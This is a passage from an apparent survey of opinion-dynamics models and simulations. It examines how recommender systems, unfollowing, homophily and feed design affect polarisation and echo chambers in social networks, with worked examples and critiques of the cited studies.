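The table also lists internal conflict, the sum of the squared distances between people's final and inner opinions.

| c | Final opinions | Polarisation | Disagreement | Internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.33 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | ±0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | ±0.67 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | ±0.83 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 0 | ±1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

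Cutting c from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers disagreement from 1 to 0.56 and raises polarisation from 1 to 2.78. With less contact between the camps, people stay closer to their inner opinions and the camps move apart. Disagreement still falls because the links between the camps carry much less weight.

Disagreement also falls if c rises from 0.5 to 1, but then polarisation falls too. An identity that Chitra and Musco take from Chen and colleagues explains the difference. In any Friedkin-Johnsen equilibrium, polarisation, internal conflict and twice the disagreement add up to a constant that depends only on the inner opinions, and here it is 4. Any fall in disagreement must therefore raise polarisation, internal conflict or both. Separating the camps raises polarisation, and mixing them raises internal conflict instead.

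### A platform that reduces disagreement

In the conference paper *Analyzing the Impact of Filter Bubbles on Social Network Polarization* (2020), Chitra and Musco used this model to examine Pariser's filter bubble theory. They added a "network administrator", which represents a platform that adjusts its feed to show users content they agree with. In each round, users' opinions first reach equilibrium. Holding those opinions fixed, the administrator then chooses the link weights that minimise disagreement, and opinions adjust to the new weights.

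With no restrictions, the administrator would set every weight to zero, because people without links have no neighbours to disagree with. Chitra and Musco therefore require each person's total link weight to stay the same, and they limit the overall change:

‖W − W₀‖ < ε·‖W₀‖

W₀ is the original matrix of weights, W is the new one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the four-person network starts at c = 0.5, c can fall to about 0.25 when ε is 0.5, and to 0.1 when ε is about 0.8.

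Because the administrator ignores how opinions will respond, its changes can end up increasing disagreement. Suppose the four people start at c = 1 and the administrator cuts c to 0.5. Disagreement immediately falls from 0.89 to 0.44, but the camps' opinions then move from ±0.33 to ±0.5, and disagreement rises to 1.

Chitra and Musco ran the model on real networks of 548 Twitter users debating the 2013 Delhi election and 556 Reddit users who had posted in the site's politics forum. They estimated opinions from the tone of users' posts and used these to calculate inner opinions with s = (I + L)z, cutting off values beyond −1 and +1. At ε = 0.5, polarisation grew by a factor of about 60 on Twitter and about 700 on Reddit. On Reddit, disagreement also rose for ε below 0.7, even though the administrator's task was to reduce it.

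The factor of 700 partly reflects a very low starting point. Polarisation on this measure cannot exceed the number of users, so on Reddit it must have started below about 0.8. That corresponds to a standard deviation in opinion of less than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to +1. By these estimates, the Reddit users almost agreed at first, so even a 700-fold increase may not have left them deeply divided.

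A theorem in the same paper shows why near-agreement can be so sensitive. It concerns random networks with two groups of n people, one with inner opinions of +1 and the other of −1. Two people in the same group have a link with probability p, and two people in different groups have one with probability q, which is no larger than p. Suppose each person can expect at least one link to the other group and enough links within their own (a number that grows like the fourth power of log n). Then, for large n and with a probability of 97%, polarisation is within constant factors of

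2n/(2nq + 1)²

where nq is the expected number of links from each person to the other group. The formula is exact if average weights replace the random links, and setting n = 2 and nq = c gives the four-person result.

The probability p does not appear in the formula, so links between allies make no difference to the order of magnitude. Reducing the links between opponents from ten per person to one raises the variance from about 0.002 to 0.11, a factor of about 49. Chitra and Musco call the low-variance state "fragile consensus". The theorem applies whatever removes the links between groups, including chance, so it does not prove that a platform would remove them. Support for that claim comes from the Twitter and Reddit runs.

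These results depend on the assumption that inner opinions never change. People with extreme inner opinions stay near the centre only because of contact with opponents, and they drift back outwards when that contact weakens. The administrator can therefore expose an existing division in inner opinions but cannot create one. Under DeGroot averaging, where people have no inner opinions to return to, the same reweighting would only delay consensus unless it cut off one group entirely.

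As a remedy, Chitra and Musco add γ times the sum of the squared link weights to the quantity the administrator minimises. Each person's total link weight is fixed, so this penalty is smallest when the weight is spread evenly, which discourages large changes to a few links. With γ at 0.2, polarisation rose by at most 4% and disagreement by at most 5% on both networks, whatever the value of ε.

The remedy probably works so well here because opinions start close together. Shifting weight away from someone who nearly agrees reduces disagreement very little, so even a small penalty outweighs the reduction. In the four-person network at c = 0.5, by contrast, opponents are one point apart, and a γ of 0.2 would not stop the administrator from cutting c as far as the constraint allows.

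In this model, only the administrator changes the links. *Curation Algorithms and Filter Bubbles in Social Networks* instead models users who adjust how many friends they follow and the quality of what they post in response to the algorithm. Curation increases polarisation when the network is fixed, but its effect on polarisation and segregation is less clear once users adjust.

### Networks that keep both low

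Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, had earlier looked for the network that minimises the sum of polarisation and disagreement, given everyone's inner opinions and a fixed total link weight. They illustrate the trade-off with three people whose inner opinions are 0, 0 and 1, and a recommender that can create one link of weight 1. Linking the two who agree produces no disagreement but leaves polarisation at 0.67. Linking one of them to the third person moves the linked pair's opinions to 0.33 and 0.67. Disagreement is then 0.11 and polarisation 0.22, so the sum is 0.33, half that of the first option.

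With P and D weighted equally, their sum simplifies to s̄ᵀ(I + L)⁻¹s̄, where s̄ is the list of inner opinions measured from their mean. Musco and colleagues prove that this is a convex function of the link weights, so any local minimum is also global and standard algorithms can find it. They also prove that disagreement alone is not convex. In the four-person network, for example, a planner starting from c = 0.5 can reduce disagreement by either separating the camps or mixing them, and a series of small improvements could lead to either outcome. The sum is 4/(1 + 2c), which always falls as c rises, so a planner who minimises the sum will mix the camps.

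Redrawing the links in the same networks reduced the sum from 199.84 to 30.11 on Twitter and from 138.02 to 0.0022 on Reddit. The best networks looked closer to random and did not consist of two blocks. Those that Musco and colleagues found each had more than 100,000 links, but they prove that some network with far fewer links always comes close to the optimum. On Twitter, 3,455 links did almost as well as 120,000. The survey *Opinion dynamics* (2025) summarises the work as showing that sparse networks are optimal, although the proof shows that they can be close to optimal.

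This is a benchmark rather than a practical policy, because the planner must know everyone's inner opinion and be free to redraw the whole network. In later work described in *Opinion dynamics*, Zhu and colleagues choose a limited number of links to add to an existing network, and Wang and Kleinberg (2023) study how popular link recommendation algorithms affect the same sum. The case for mixing also depends on people always moving towards those they are linked to, including opponents. If contact with opponents pushed people away, the recommended links could do harm.

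### Homophily without bias

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, prove that under DeGroot averaging with mutual links, homophily cannot push opinions further apart than they were at the start, however strongly people prefer others like themselves. In each round, the weighted sum of squared differences between neighbours' opinions falls or stays the same, even when some people never change their minds.

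Dandekar and colleagues call an increase in this sum "polarizing", but the theorem is about gaps between neighbours. They note that averaging can increase the total gap across all pairs of people, at least for a time. For example, four people might hold opinions of 1, 0, 0 and 0. If one person at 0 copies the person at 1 while everyone else gives others' opinions very little weight, the opinions become roughly 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the variance rises from 0.19 to 0.25.

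Dandekar and colleagues' result does not contradict Chitra and Musco's. Chitra and Musco compare final opinions under two sets of link weights, while Dandekar and colleagues compare opinions on one network before and after people influence each other. In the four-person network, final opinions are less extreme than inner opinions whenever c is above 0, but they are further apart when c is lower.

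To produce divergence, Dandekar and colleagues add biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence that confirms one's view and scrutinise evidence against it. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and a parameter b sets the strength of the bias:

xᵢ(t+1) = [wᵢᵢ·xᵢ + xᵢ^b·Sᵢ] / [wᵢᵢ + xᵢ^b·Sᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)^b·(dᵢ − Sᵢ)]

Here wᵢᵢ is the weight on the person's own opinion, and Sᵢ is the weighted sum of the neighbours' opinions. With b = 0, the formula is DeGroot averaging. For example, a person at 0.6 has neighbours who average 0.5 and gives equal weight to self and neighbours. This person moves to 0.55 with b = 0, stays at 0.6 with b = 1, and moves away from the neighbours to 0.62 with b = 2.

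The main theorem covers two groups of equal size that start at opposite opinions, such as 0.7 and 0.3. People have links within their own group h times as densely as to the other, and everyone has the same bias. The outcome depends on b and h:

- If b is at least 1, the groups move to the extremes of 1 and 0, however weak the homophily.
- If b is below 1 but at least 2/(h + 1), they settle at two separate opinions.
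- If b is below 2/(h + 1), everyone converges on 0.5.

Homophily alone therefore does not divide the groups, but it can determine whether they reach consensus when people are moderately biased. With bias b = 0.5, groups with homophily h = 2 reach consensus, while groups with h = 5 settle at about 0.93 and 0.07, further apart than their starting opinions of 0.7 and 0.3.

Dandekar and colleagues also analysed three simplified recommenders for a shop that sells "red" and "blue" books. A customer's opinion is the share of their books that are red, but the recommenders have no access to the colours. They use random walks from the customer to a book they own, then to another owner of that book, and then to one of that owner's books. A recommender polarises a customer who leans red if the share of red books among the recommendations they accept is higher than the share among the books they already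 own.

SimplePPR runs many such walks and recommends the book they reach most often. With enough customers, books and walks, a customer whose books are 60% red will always get a red recommendation, so this algorithm polarises even customers who accept both colours equally often. SimpleSALSA recommends the book where a single walk ends. If customers' tastes are spread evenly from all blue to all red, the customer with 60% red books gets a red recommendation only 53% of the time. If that customer is unbiased, they therefore move towards the middle. If they accept red books with probability 0.6 and blue with probability 0.4, 63% of the recommendations they accept are red, so they become more extreme. SimpleICF picks one of the customer's books at random and recommends the book that walks from it reach most often, which has the same colour as the one picked. The customer with 60% red books therefore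 gets a red recommendation 60% of the time, so SimpleICF, like SimpleSALSA, polarises only biased customers. SimplePPR polarises unbiased customers too because it combines walks through all of a customer's books before choosing the top one, so even a slight majority of one colour determines every recommendation.

### Closed loops with one user

The single-reader model of Rossi and colleagues also has an exact solution. If the recommender permanently favours positive articles, the reader's opinion on average approaches

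[α·o(0) + γ·(1 − 2ε)]/(α + γ)

where α is the weight of the original prejudice o(0), γ is the weight of each headline, and ε is the share of recommendations from the less favoured side. If the recommender favours negative articles, the plus sign becomes a minus. Both outcomes are possible when the prejudice lies between −(γ/α)(1 − 2ε) and +(γ/α)(1 − 2ε). With α = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, these limits are ±0.45. A reader who starts at 0.3 can end up around 0.5 or around −0.1, depending on early clicks, whereas one who starts at 0.6 ends up around 0.7.

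Pappalardo and colleagues use "radicalisation" for an individual's move towards an extreme and reserve "polarisation" for the whole system. The distinction matters here because the recommender can make everyone more extreme without dividing them, as it does when everyone starts at 0.6. If everyone starts at 0.3, the same recommender can split identical readers into two camps by chance.

The solution also shows how much added randomness reduces clicks. Compared with random recommendations, the recommender shifts opinion by γ(1 − 2ε)/(α + γ) and, for a reader with no prejudice, raises the click rate by γ(1 − 2ε)²/[2(α + γ)]. Because 1 − 2ε is squared in the second formula, adding enough randomness to halve the shift in opinion removes three quarters of the extra clicks.

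*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and each item by a list of numbers. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score, which it uses to predict how likely the user is to like the item. Items with higher scores are more likely to be shown, and the system updates the user's list after each reaction.

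The key assumption is that users drift, meaning that they like items with positive scores slightly more than the system predicts and items with negative scores slightly less. For a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 66% under the paper's drift function with a sensitivity of 0.1. The system raises its estimate, and the user's liking then exceeds the new prediction too. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, the numbers in the user's list grow in overall size at every step of the expected dynamics. The dynamics stay still only when the user is completely indifferent, and any slight preference leads away from that state.

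Without drift, the predictions would be right on average and the expected update would be zero. The proof therefore shows what follows if recommendations strengthen tastes, but does not establish whether they do. It also concerns only one user's preferences for items, so it does not show whether different users would become more or less alike.

### A recommender that looks beyond the user

Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, model users in a social network and propose a recommender that uses the network. Users hold opinions on several topics, which follow the Friedkin-Johnsen model and respond to both neighbours and content creators. The creators also adjust their positions to suit their audiences. A "greedy" recommender gives each user the creator with the closest views. Schüepp and colleagues prove that if users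 have no social links and creators never change their positions, each user stays with one creator and moves steadily closer to that creator's opinion.

Another theorem covers users who have neighbours but whose creators stay the same. Opinions then settle, and the more neighbours influence a user, the less recommendations do. This trade-off largely follows from the model's setup, because each person's weights on neighbours and recommended content must add up to 1. Whether neighbours counteract clustering depends on who they are, and a user whose friends all share the same view gains little diversity from them.

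The proposed recommender averages the opinions of the user and everyone who can influence that user through a chain of at most d links, then offers creators close to this average. With d = 0, it is the greedy recommender. In the earlier example of two triangles joined by a link, the average for a person at +1 with no direct link to the other triangle is still 1 at d = 1, which covers only that person's own triangle. The average falls to 0.5 at d = 2, which adds one opponent, and to 0 at d = 3, which includes everyone. If no link joined the triangles, the average would stay at 1 for every d.

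Schüepp and colleagues used simulations to test whether the design reduces clustering, but did not prove that it does. With 600 users and 50 creators, the greedy recommender produced distinct clusters around creators. At d = 3, clustering dropped sharply and users still received content fairly close to their views, but at d = 6 satisfaction was much lower. The researchers also compared d = 0 with d = 3 in a simulation that used the friendship network of 4,039 Facebook users and artificial opinions.

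Clustering is measured with the silhouette coefficient, which compares each opinion's average distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. Like NCI, it stays the same if all opinions move proportionally towards the centre, so the variance is also needed to show whether the population has become less divided.

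## Simulations of unfollowing and of feeds that select posts

In most of the proofs above, users never choose their own links. Simulations can let users change their opinions and their links at the same time, with or without a recommender.

### What users do without a recommender

Holme and Newman (2006), in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, used a simple model in which people change both their links and their opinions. Opinions are labels, like religions, with no distances between them, and there is one label for every ten people. At each step, the model picks a person at random. With probability φ, one of that person's links moves to someone who holds the same opinion. Otherwise, the person copies a random neighbour's opinion.

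Both moves tend to remove disagreement between neighbours, so every run ends with separate groups that agree internally. The value of φ determines how many groups there are. At φ = 1 nobody changes their mind, and a population of 3,200 ends up in roughly 320 groups of about ten. At φ = 0 nobody changes a link. In a random network with four links per person, about 98% of people are connected, directly or through others, and they all end up with the same opinion. The outcome switches at a φ of about 0.458, from one large community below that value to a wide variety of opinions above it.

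Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*, built a model closer to social media. Opinions run from −1 to +1, and the standard network has 100 users and 400 one-way links. Each user sees the ten latest messages from the accounts they follow. The user's opinion moves a fraction μ of the way towards the average of the messages within 0.4 of it. With probability q, the user also picks a message outside that limit, unfollows whoever posted or reposted it and follows someone else. Suppose a user at 0.1 sees messages at 0.3, 0.4 and −0.6. The first two are within the limit and average 0.35, so if μ is 0.5, the user's opinion moves halfway there, to 0.225. The user may also unfollow the account that posted or reposted the message at −0.6.

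Influence without unfollowing can divide opinions after a long time, but it doesn't change the links. Unfollowing without influence gathers like-minded people, though the groups may take very long to separate. With any amount of both influence and unfollowing, separate groups that agreed internally formed in all but a few runs, in which a group was too small to absorb all its members' links. When μ and q were both above 0.1, the groups formed in a fraction of the time. A limit of 0.4 gave two groups on average, smaller limits gave more, and a large enough limit gave one.

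Sasahara and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the new account: at random, from the accounts whose reposted messages appear on the screen, or from a recommender that offers people who recently posted agreeable messages. The network in their model split under all three methods, but more than twice as fast with the recommender. The final groups were similar in number and in how far apart they were. When opinions are spread evenly, only about 36% of strangers lie within 0.4 of a user, so someone who picks at random needs nearly three attempts on average to find an agreeable account. The recommender finds one at the first attempt, which probably explains the difference in speed.

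Sasahara and colleagues also compared the model with a network of 18,470 Twitter users who retweeted each other before the 2010 US midterm elections. They stopped the simulation when it was as segregated as the Twitter network, so the match in segregation is not evidence for the model. The share of closed triads also matched. These are groups of three in which a user follows two accounts and one of the accounts follows the other, so the same message can reach the user by two routes. If the simulation continues, it eventually removes every link between people who disagree, which had not happened on Twitter.

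Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe (2026), in *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers*, reran a version of this model with a stricter test for echo chambers. Members of a group must all be able to reach each other through links, keep at least half of their links inside the group, hold practically identical opinions and never have drifted apart since the group formed. All 200 runs contained at least one such group, and the number of groups fell as tolerance rose. But runs averaged only 1.7 groups, which together contained 97% of the agents, and in the run that Kataoka and colleagues illustrate, everyone holds the same opinion. A society in full agreement therefore passes their test, a weakness it shares with ECI.

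### When like-minded people push each other further

Bounded confidence cannot produce opinions more extreme than those at the start. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, added the mechanism that Sunstein described, in which people who agree reinforce each other. Opinions have no upper or lower limit, and each one changes at the rate

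dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + K·Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(t)·tanh(α·xⱼ)

The first term pulls a person's opinion back towards 0 when they hear from nobody. Aᵢⱼ is 1 while person i is hearing from person j and 0 otherwise, and K is the strength of social influence. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, which caps the influence of extreme opinions. A larger α gives moderate opinions more influence. Baumann and colleagues interpret α as a measure of how controversial the topic is.

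Suppose two people hear from each other constantly and K = 3. If both start at 0.2 and α is 3, their opinions rise to about 3. If α is 0.05, their influence on each other is too weak to offset the pull towards 0, and both opinions fade. If α is 3 and they start on opposite sides, at 0.3 and −0.2, they first move towards each other and then both drift to about 3. In this model, contact between opponents removes their disagreement but leaves both with more extreme opinions than they started with.

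Baumann and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who repeatedly contact others when active. Person i chooses person j with a probability proportional to |xᵢ − xⱼ|^(−β), where x is a person's opinion, so a higher β means stronger homophily. On an uncontroversial topic, everyone converged on 0. On a controversial topic, the whole population became extreme on the same side without homophily, but split into two extreme camps with β = 3. The split is temporary in principle, but its lifetime grows at least exponentially with β and soon exceeds what a simulation can cover. Baumann and colleagues also derive the level of controversy, α, at which consensus breaks down without homophily. For K = 3 and their other standard settings, their formula gives an α of about 0.54.

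Homophily therefore determines whether users form one camp or two, while influence and controversy determine whether opinions become extreme. The model reproduces two patterns in Twitter debates on gun control, abortion and Obamacare: the most active users hold the most extreme opinions, and users resemble their neighbours. Sasahara and colleagues' model also puts similar users together, but without reinforcement, so the second pattern is not enough to identify the mechanism at work on Twitter.

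Baumann and colleagues note that β may include the effect of platform algorithms as well as people's own preferences.

### Meeting people with similar opinions

Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, attributed the preference for similar people entirely to the platform. They started from the Deffuant model of bounded confidence, in which people meet in pairs. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and anyone can meet anyone. Once the program has picked person i, it picks a partner j with probability

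pᵢ(j) = dᵢⱼ^(−γ)/Σₖ dᵢₖ^(−γ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two opinions and γ is the strength of the algorithm's bias. At γ = 0 all partners are equally likely. At γ = 1 someone 0.1 away is four times as likely to be chosen as someone 0.4 away, and at γ = 2 sixteen times.

For each setting, Sîrbu and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 500 people and calculated the effective number of clusters, which gives little weight to tiny groups.

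| Confidence limit | Clusters without bias | Clusters with bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | rises towards 3 |
| 0.32 | 1 | close to 2 at γ = 1.6 |
| 0.35 | 1 | extra clusters appear from γ = 1.3 |
| above 0.40 | 1 | 1 |

The average distance between opinions also rose, so the population became more divided as well as more fragmented. The bias had these effects near the limits at which the number of clusters changes even without bias. Tolerant populations still reached consensus, but much more slowly. At a limit of 0.4, the time to settle grew roughly as exp(γ^3.4). A guide curve that Sîrbu and colleagues draw beside their results rises from 35 meetings per person without bias to about 95 at γ = 1 and 1,850 at γ = 1.5.

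The delay occurs because each meeting reduces the total distance between opinions in proportion to the gap between the two people who meet, and the bias makes most of those gaps small. Even with no confidence limit, many clusters coexisted for a long time before they merged. Sîrbu and colleagues argue that such a consensus may never appear in practice, since real debates do not last forever.

In their baseline, people meet at random rather than choosing their own contacts. The formula for the algorithm's bias is the same one Baumann and colleagues use for homophily. The simulation therefore shows the effect of selective contact, whether people or an algorithm do the selecting, and does not isolate the platform's contribution.

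The result also depends on the assumption that people's opinions never move away from those of their opponents. Sîrbu and colleagues point out that if hostile encounters pushed opinions apart, an algorithm that prevented such encounters could promote consensus. They also cite a study in which homophily made agreement easier to reach in the Deffuant model, the opposite of their own finding. Using a real network can change the outcome too. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* adds mass media to the model and starts it from a Twitter network of Italians arguing about footballers who took the knee during the Euro 2020 tournament. In this setting, algorithmic bias made the discussion less polarised.

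### Filtering rules and the shape of the network

Perra and Rocha (2019), in *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*, kept friendships fixed and varied only which posts a user sees. Their 100,000 simulated users each hold either opinion A or opinion B. An active user posts their opinion and then reads up to 20 posts from friends. If 30% of these favour A, the user adopts A with probability 30%. A filter selects the posts at random, oldest first, newest first, or by preference, with those that match the user's current opinion at the top.

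When the two opinions started with equal support, they kept it under every filter and on every network. When A started with 20%, it stayed there under the random and time-based filters, but the preference filter cut it to between 6% and 9% within 500 steps. For example, if a user has 40 posts waiting, 8 for A and 32 for B, the preference filter shows someone who holds B 20 posts for B, so they cannot switch. It shows someone who holds A all 8 posts for A but also 12 for B, so they switch with probability 60%. Under personalisation, then, only the minority sees opposing posts. Personalisation also reduces opinion polarisation. If A and B count as −1 and +1, a fall in A from 20% to 8% lowers the variance from 0.64 to 0.29.

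Whether like-minded neighbourhoods formed depended mainly on the structure of the network. They were common where a user's friends were often friends with each other, and somewhat less common on a regular grid. Where a user's friends were rarely friends with each other, the preference filter produced only a few from an equal start, and none if the network also had hubs (users with very many links). With only five posts on the screen, the random and newest-first filters produced more sorting in tightly knit networks than the preference filter did, so this kind of sorting does not require personalisation.

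Perra and Rocha also let the platform replace some posts with its own posts supporting A. When it replaced 10% of posts, almost everyone supported A by step 500, even when only 20% did at the start. When it replaced 5%, the preference filter slowed the spread of A in tightly knit networks, because groups of like-minded friends shielded their members from the platform's posts.

People in that model never reject what they read. Ferraz de Arruda, Cardoso and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling how social network algorithms can influence opinion polarization*, allowed for rejection. Opinions run from −1 to +1, and a user who sees a post moves 0.1 towards it or 0.1 away from it. A post 0.4 away attracts the reader 80% of the time, and a post 1.6 away repels the reader 80% of the time. Users who are repelled by a post from someone more than 1 away may replace that friend with a random person. The algorithm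 decides which friends receive a post, using the distance x between their opinion and the author's. One of its rules delivers the post with probability

P(x) = cos²(πx/4 + φ)

where φ is a setting that ranges from favouring similar friends to favouring dissimilar ones.

When the algorithm delivered every post to all friends, opinions never formed two peaks, whatever users chose to post. The clearest two-peaked distributions appeared when users posted without regard to their own opinion and φ was about 1.5. At that setting, the formula gives a friend 0.2 away less than a 1% chance of seeing the post and a friend 1.8 away a 95% chance. The most divisive feeds therefore withheld posts from like-minded friends, the reverse of a filter bubble. These feeds probably divide users partly because people in a uniform group receive hardly any posts, so their opinions stop moving once they reach a camp.

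Echo chambers formed only when users could also replace friends, or when the network already consisted of distinct communities. Otherwise, opinions could split into two peaks while people remained linked to both sides.

### Adding a feed to unfollowing

Zhao and colleagues simulated users who follow, unfollow and repost on a network with a feed that recommends posts. The network has 500 agents, each following about 15 others at random, and opinions start evenly spread between −1 and +1. At every step, an agent sees posts from the accounts it follows and ten recommended posts. It then moves a fraction α of the way towards the average of all the posts it sees that are within 0.45 of its own opinion. With probability q, it unfollows one account whose post was outside that limit and follows an account whose recommended post was within it. With probability p, it reposts a post it agrees with instead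 of stating its own opinion.

The feed therefore acts in two ways, by changing what agents read and by supplying the accounts they can follow next. Zhao and colleagues compare three versions:

- The random feed picks any posts from accounts that the agent does not follow.
- The structure-based feed picks recent posts by the agents who have the most neighbours in common with the user.
- The opinion-based feed picks the posts closest to the user's own opinion.

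The simulations covered 1,024 combinations of settings, each run 36 times. Runs ended in either consensus or division, and differed in whether the network segregated before or after opinions diverged.

Much of that order depends on how quickly users learn. With a random feed and q = 0.025, opinions diverged first when α was 0.05, while the network segregated first when α was 0.005. Quick learners form opinion clusters before replacing many links, whereas slow learners have time to replace their links while opinions are still spread out.

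When α and q were similar, opinion-based feeds shifted runs towards segregation first, partly by slowing opinion change. Suppose α is 0.05 and a user at 0.2 sees six agreeable posts, averaging 0.4, from followed accounts. A random feed might add four agreeable posts with the same average, and the user would move by 0.01. An opinion-based feed adds ten posts at almost exactly 0.2, which bring the average closer to the user's own opinion, so the user moves by less than 0.004. In one pair of runs with α and q both at 0.05, the population took 351 steps to settle with a random feed and 605 with an opinion-based one.

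Meanwhile, users keep replacing links. An account suggested by a random feed may hold an opinion 0.4 away from the user's and fall outside the limit as soon as either opinion shifts. An account from the opinion-based feed holds nearly the same opinion as the user, so the link is more likely to last. The network can therefore split into separate groups while opinions have hardly changed.

Structure-based feeds tend to let opinions diverge before the recommendations become one-sided. In the initial random network, having neighbours in common is unrelated to opinion, so these recommendations influence people in the same way as random ones. They become one-sided only after the network does, and even then they are more mixed than the accounts a user already follows. If 80% of the accounts that people follow belong to their own camp, the share among the accounts two links away, which the feed draws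 on, is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

This ordering has exceptions. In some runs where influence was much stronger than unfollowing, opinion-based feeds made opinions diverge first. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to two clusters merging abruptly after indirect influence had brought them together. In populations that reached consensus, opinion-based feeds, which can isolate individuals early, also reduced the temporary polarisation along the way.

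Zhao and colleagues conclude that opinion-based feeds delay collective polarisation but ultimately intensify it. Their evidence that it intensifies concerns links more than opinions. In runs where segregation came first, opinion-based feeds produced 7% more closed triads than structure-based ones. In runs that ended divided, the path that polarisation took was about equally long under both. The extra closed triads mean that people hear the same view by more routes, but they don't show that the camps' views are further apart.

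Their finding that opinion-based feeds bring unfollowing forward by 32% should also be interpreted cautiously, because they measure time as a fraction of each run. An event at step 200 comes halfway through a run of 400 steps but a third of the way through a run of 600. Opinion-based runs took longer to settle when unfollowing was faster than influence, which could account for part of the 32%.

### What reposting adds

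Without reposting, runs in which the network segregated first almost always ended in consensus. With reposting, a sizeable share of these runs ended with two or more opinion camps. Reposting made little difference to runs in which opinions diverged first.

A repost carries the original author's opinion to people who do not follow that author, which might connect groups but can also break links between people who agree. Suppose a user is at 0, a friend at 0.3 and a post at 0.7. The friend is within 0.45 of the post and reposts it. The user is more than 0.45 from the post and may unfollow the friend, even though their opinions are close. In segregation-first runs, reposting increased the number of unfollowings by 34% and spread them later into the run. Opinions moved less on average but more erratically, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as small groups getting stuck before they could merge.

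Reposting had the opposite effect in one of their illustrative runs. With a random feed and α and q both at 0.05, the population split into two camps without reposting. With a repost probability of 10%, occasional posts from the other side gradually brought the camps together until they merged, although this took more than nine times as many steps. Whether reposting divides people depends on how fast they learn and unfollow, as well as on the feed.

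Sorting runs by the order in which segregation and polarisation occurred could also distort the results, because that order is an outcome and reposting could affect which runs fall into each group. Zhao and colleagues found the order largely stable across repost rates, which makes a serious distortion less likely. Comparing all runs with the same α, q and feed would avoid the problem.

### Remedies that change with the stage

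Because different feeds lead to different sequences, Zhao and colleagues propose that platforms switch between them as a debate develops. At the start, a platform would recommend varied content within users' confidence limits and make reposts less visible. As echo chambers began to form, it would use structure-based recommendations if opinions were diverging before the network segregated. If the network was segregating first, it would use content-based recommendations and encourage reposting, to produce several camps instead of two. Once the network had hardened, the platform would use structure-based recommendations to open it up again.

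They did not simulate any of these switches. Each of their runs uses one feed from beginning to end, so the results don't show what happens when a platform introduces a feed partway through.

The early remedy has the most support. Opinion-based feeds reduced temporary polarisation in populations that reached consensus, and runs without reposting where segregation came first usually reached consensus. But the simulated feed picks the posts closest to a user's opinion, while the proposed feed would show varied posts within the limit. By the reasoning above, varied posts would pull opinions harder and might lead to a different sequence.

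In the middle stage, the platform would need to know which sequence was under way, but the pathway index cannot show this in time. The aim is also debatable, because three equal camps at −1, 0 and +1 have a lower variance than two camps at the extremes (0.67 compared with 1), yet each camp could still be closed to the others.

The late remedy conflicts with the model. Zhao and colleagues treat a high number of closed triads as a sign of a hardened network, yet in a separate test the structure-based feed produced 60% more of them than the random feed. If every link stays inside a camp, all accounts that share neighbours with a user belong to that user's camp, so the feed cannot suggest anyone outside it. Even if it could, users in camps at −0.5 and +0.5 would be too far apart to influence each other under a limit of 0.45, and they would not follow each other. Zhao and colleagues also find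 that the chance of escaping an established cluster shrinks over time.

Sasahara and colleagues recommend almost the opposite. They say platforms should avoid closing triads when they suggest accounts, choose friends of friends for diversity of opinion, and warn users who are about to unfollow their only source of a certain kind of information. These measures act before the last links between groups disappear, when they can still work under bounded confidence. To test either approach directly, researchers could save the state of a simulation at several stages, continue it from each one under different feeds and compare the outcomes.

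### Confidence limits, network size and ideal recommenders

The confidence limit largely determines whether these populations can divide at all. Zhao and colleagues tried limits from 0.05 to 1 with random recommendations and found that two camps were typical at about 0.4. They then chose 0.45 to compare feeds, so that two camps would remain common but some runs would reach consensus. Their opinion scale runs from −1 to +1, so this limit equals 0.225 on the scale from 0 to 1 that Sîrbu and colleagues use. The choice is sensible for finding differences between feeds, but small changes also have the largest effects near this limit, and Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the comparison at others.

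The 1,024 combinations also left out the random feed, so those runs compare two recommenders with each other and not with a null model. A separate test ran the structure-based feed and the random feed 100 times each, and the results were similar on everything except closed triads. At least for those settings, most of the segregation and polarisation came from influence and unfollowing.

Population size also affects the results. Sîrbu and colleagues compared populations of 100 to 1,000 and found that small ones split at confidence limits where larger ones reached consensus. In Sasahara and colleagues' model, the time until echo chambers appeared grew in proportion to the number of users. They also had to raise the confidence limit from 0.4 to 0.65 to reproduce two camps in their simulation of 18,470 users, so the suitable limit may depend on network size.

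The number of agents also affects how precisely a feed can match opinions. Among 500 evenly spread agents, the ten closest strangers lie within about 0.02 of the user, but among 50 they would lie within about 0.3. A platform with millions of users has many more near-identical people to choose from, but it has to infer their opinions from behaviour, whereas the simulated feed uses exact opinions. If each opinion estimate had a typical error of 0.2, posts that looked like perfect matches would typically differ from the user's opinion by about 0.28. Most would still fall within a limit of 0.45, but they would shift opinions in ways that the ideal feed does not, and the links they led to would be less likely to last.

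## Simulations of systems that recommend people to follow

A people recommender can rank candidates using only the record of who follows whom, without estimating anyone's opinion. Its effect on clustering then depends on how closely people's opinions already match those of the people they follow. Researchers have simulated both this kind of recommender and an idealised kind that uses everyone's exact opinion.

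### How a recommender scores candidates

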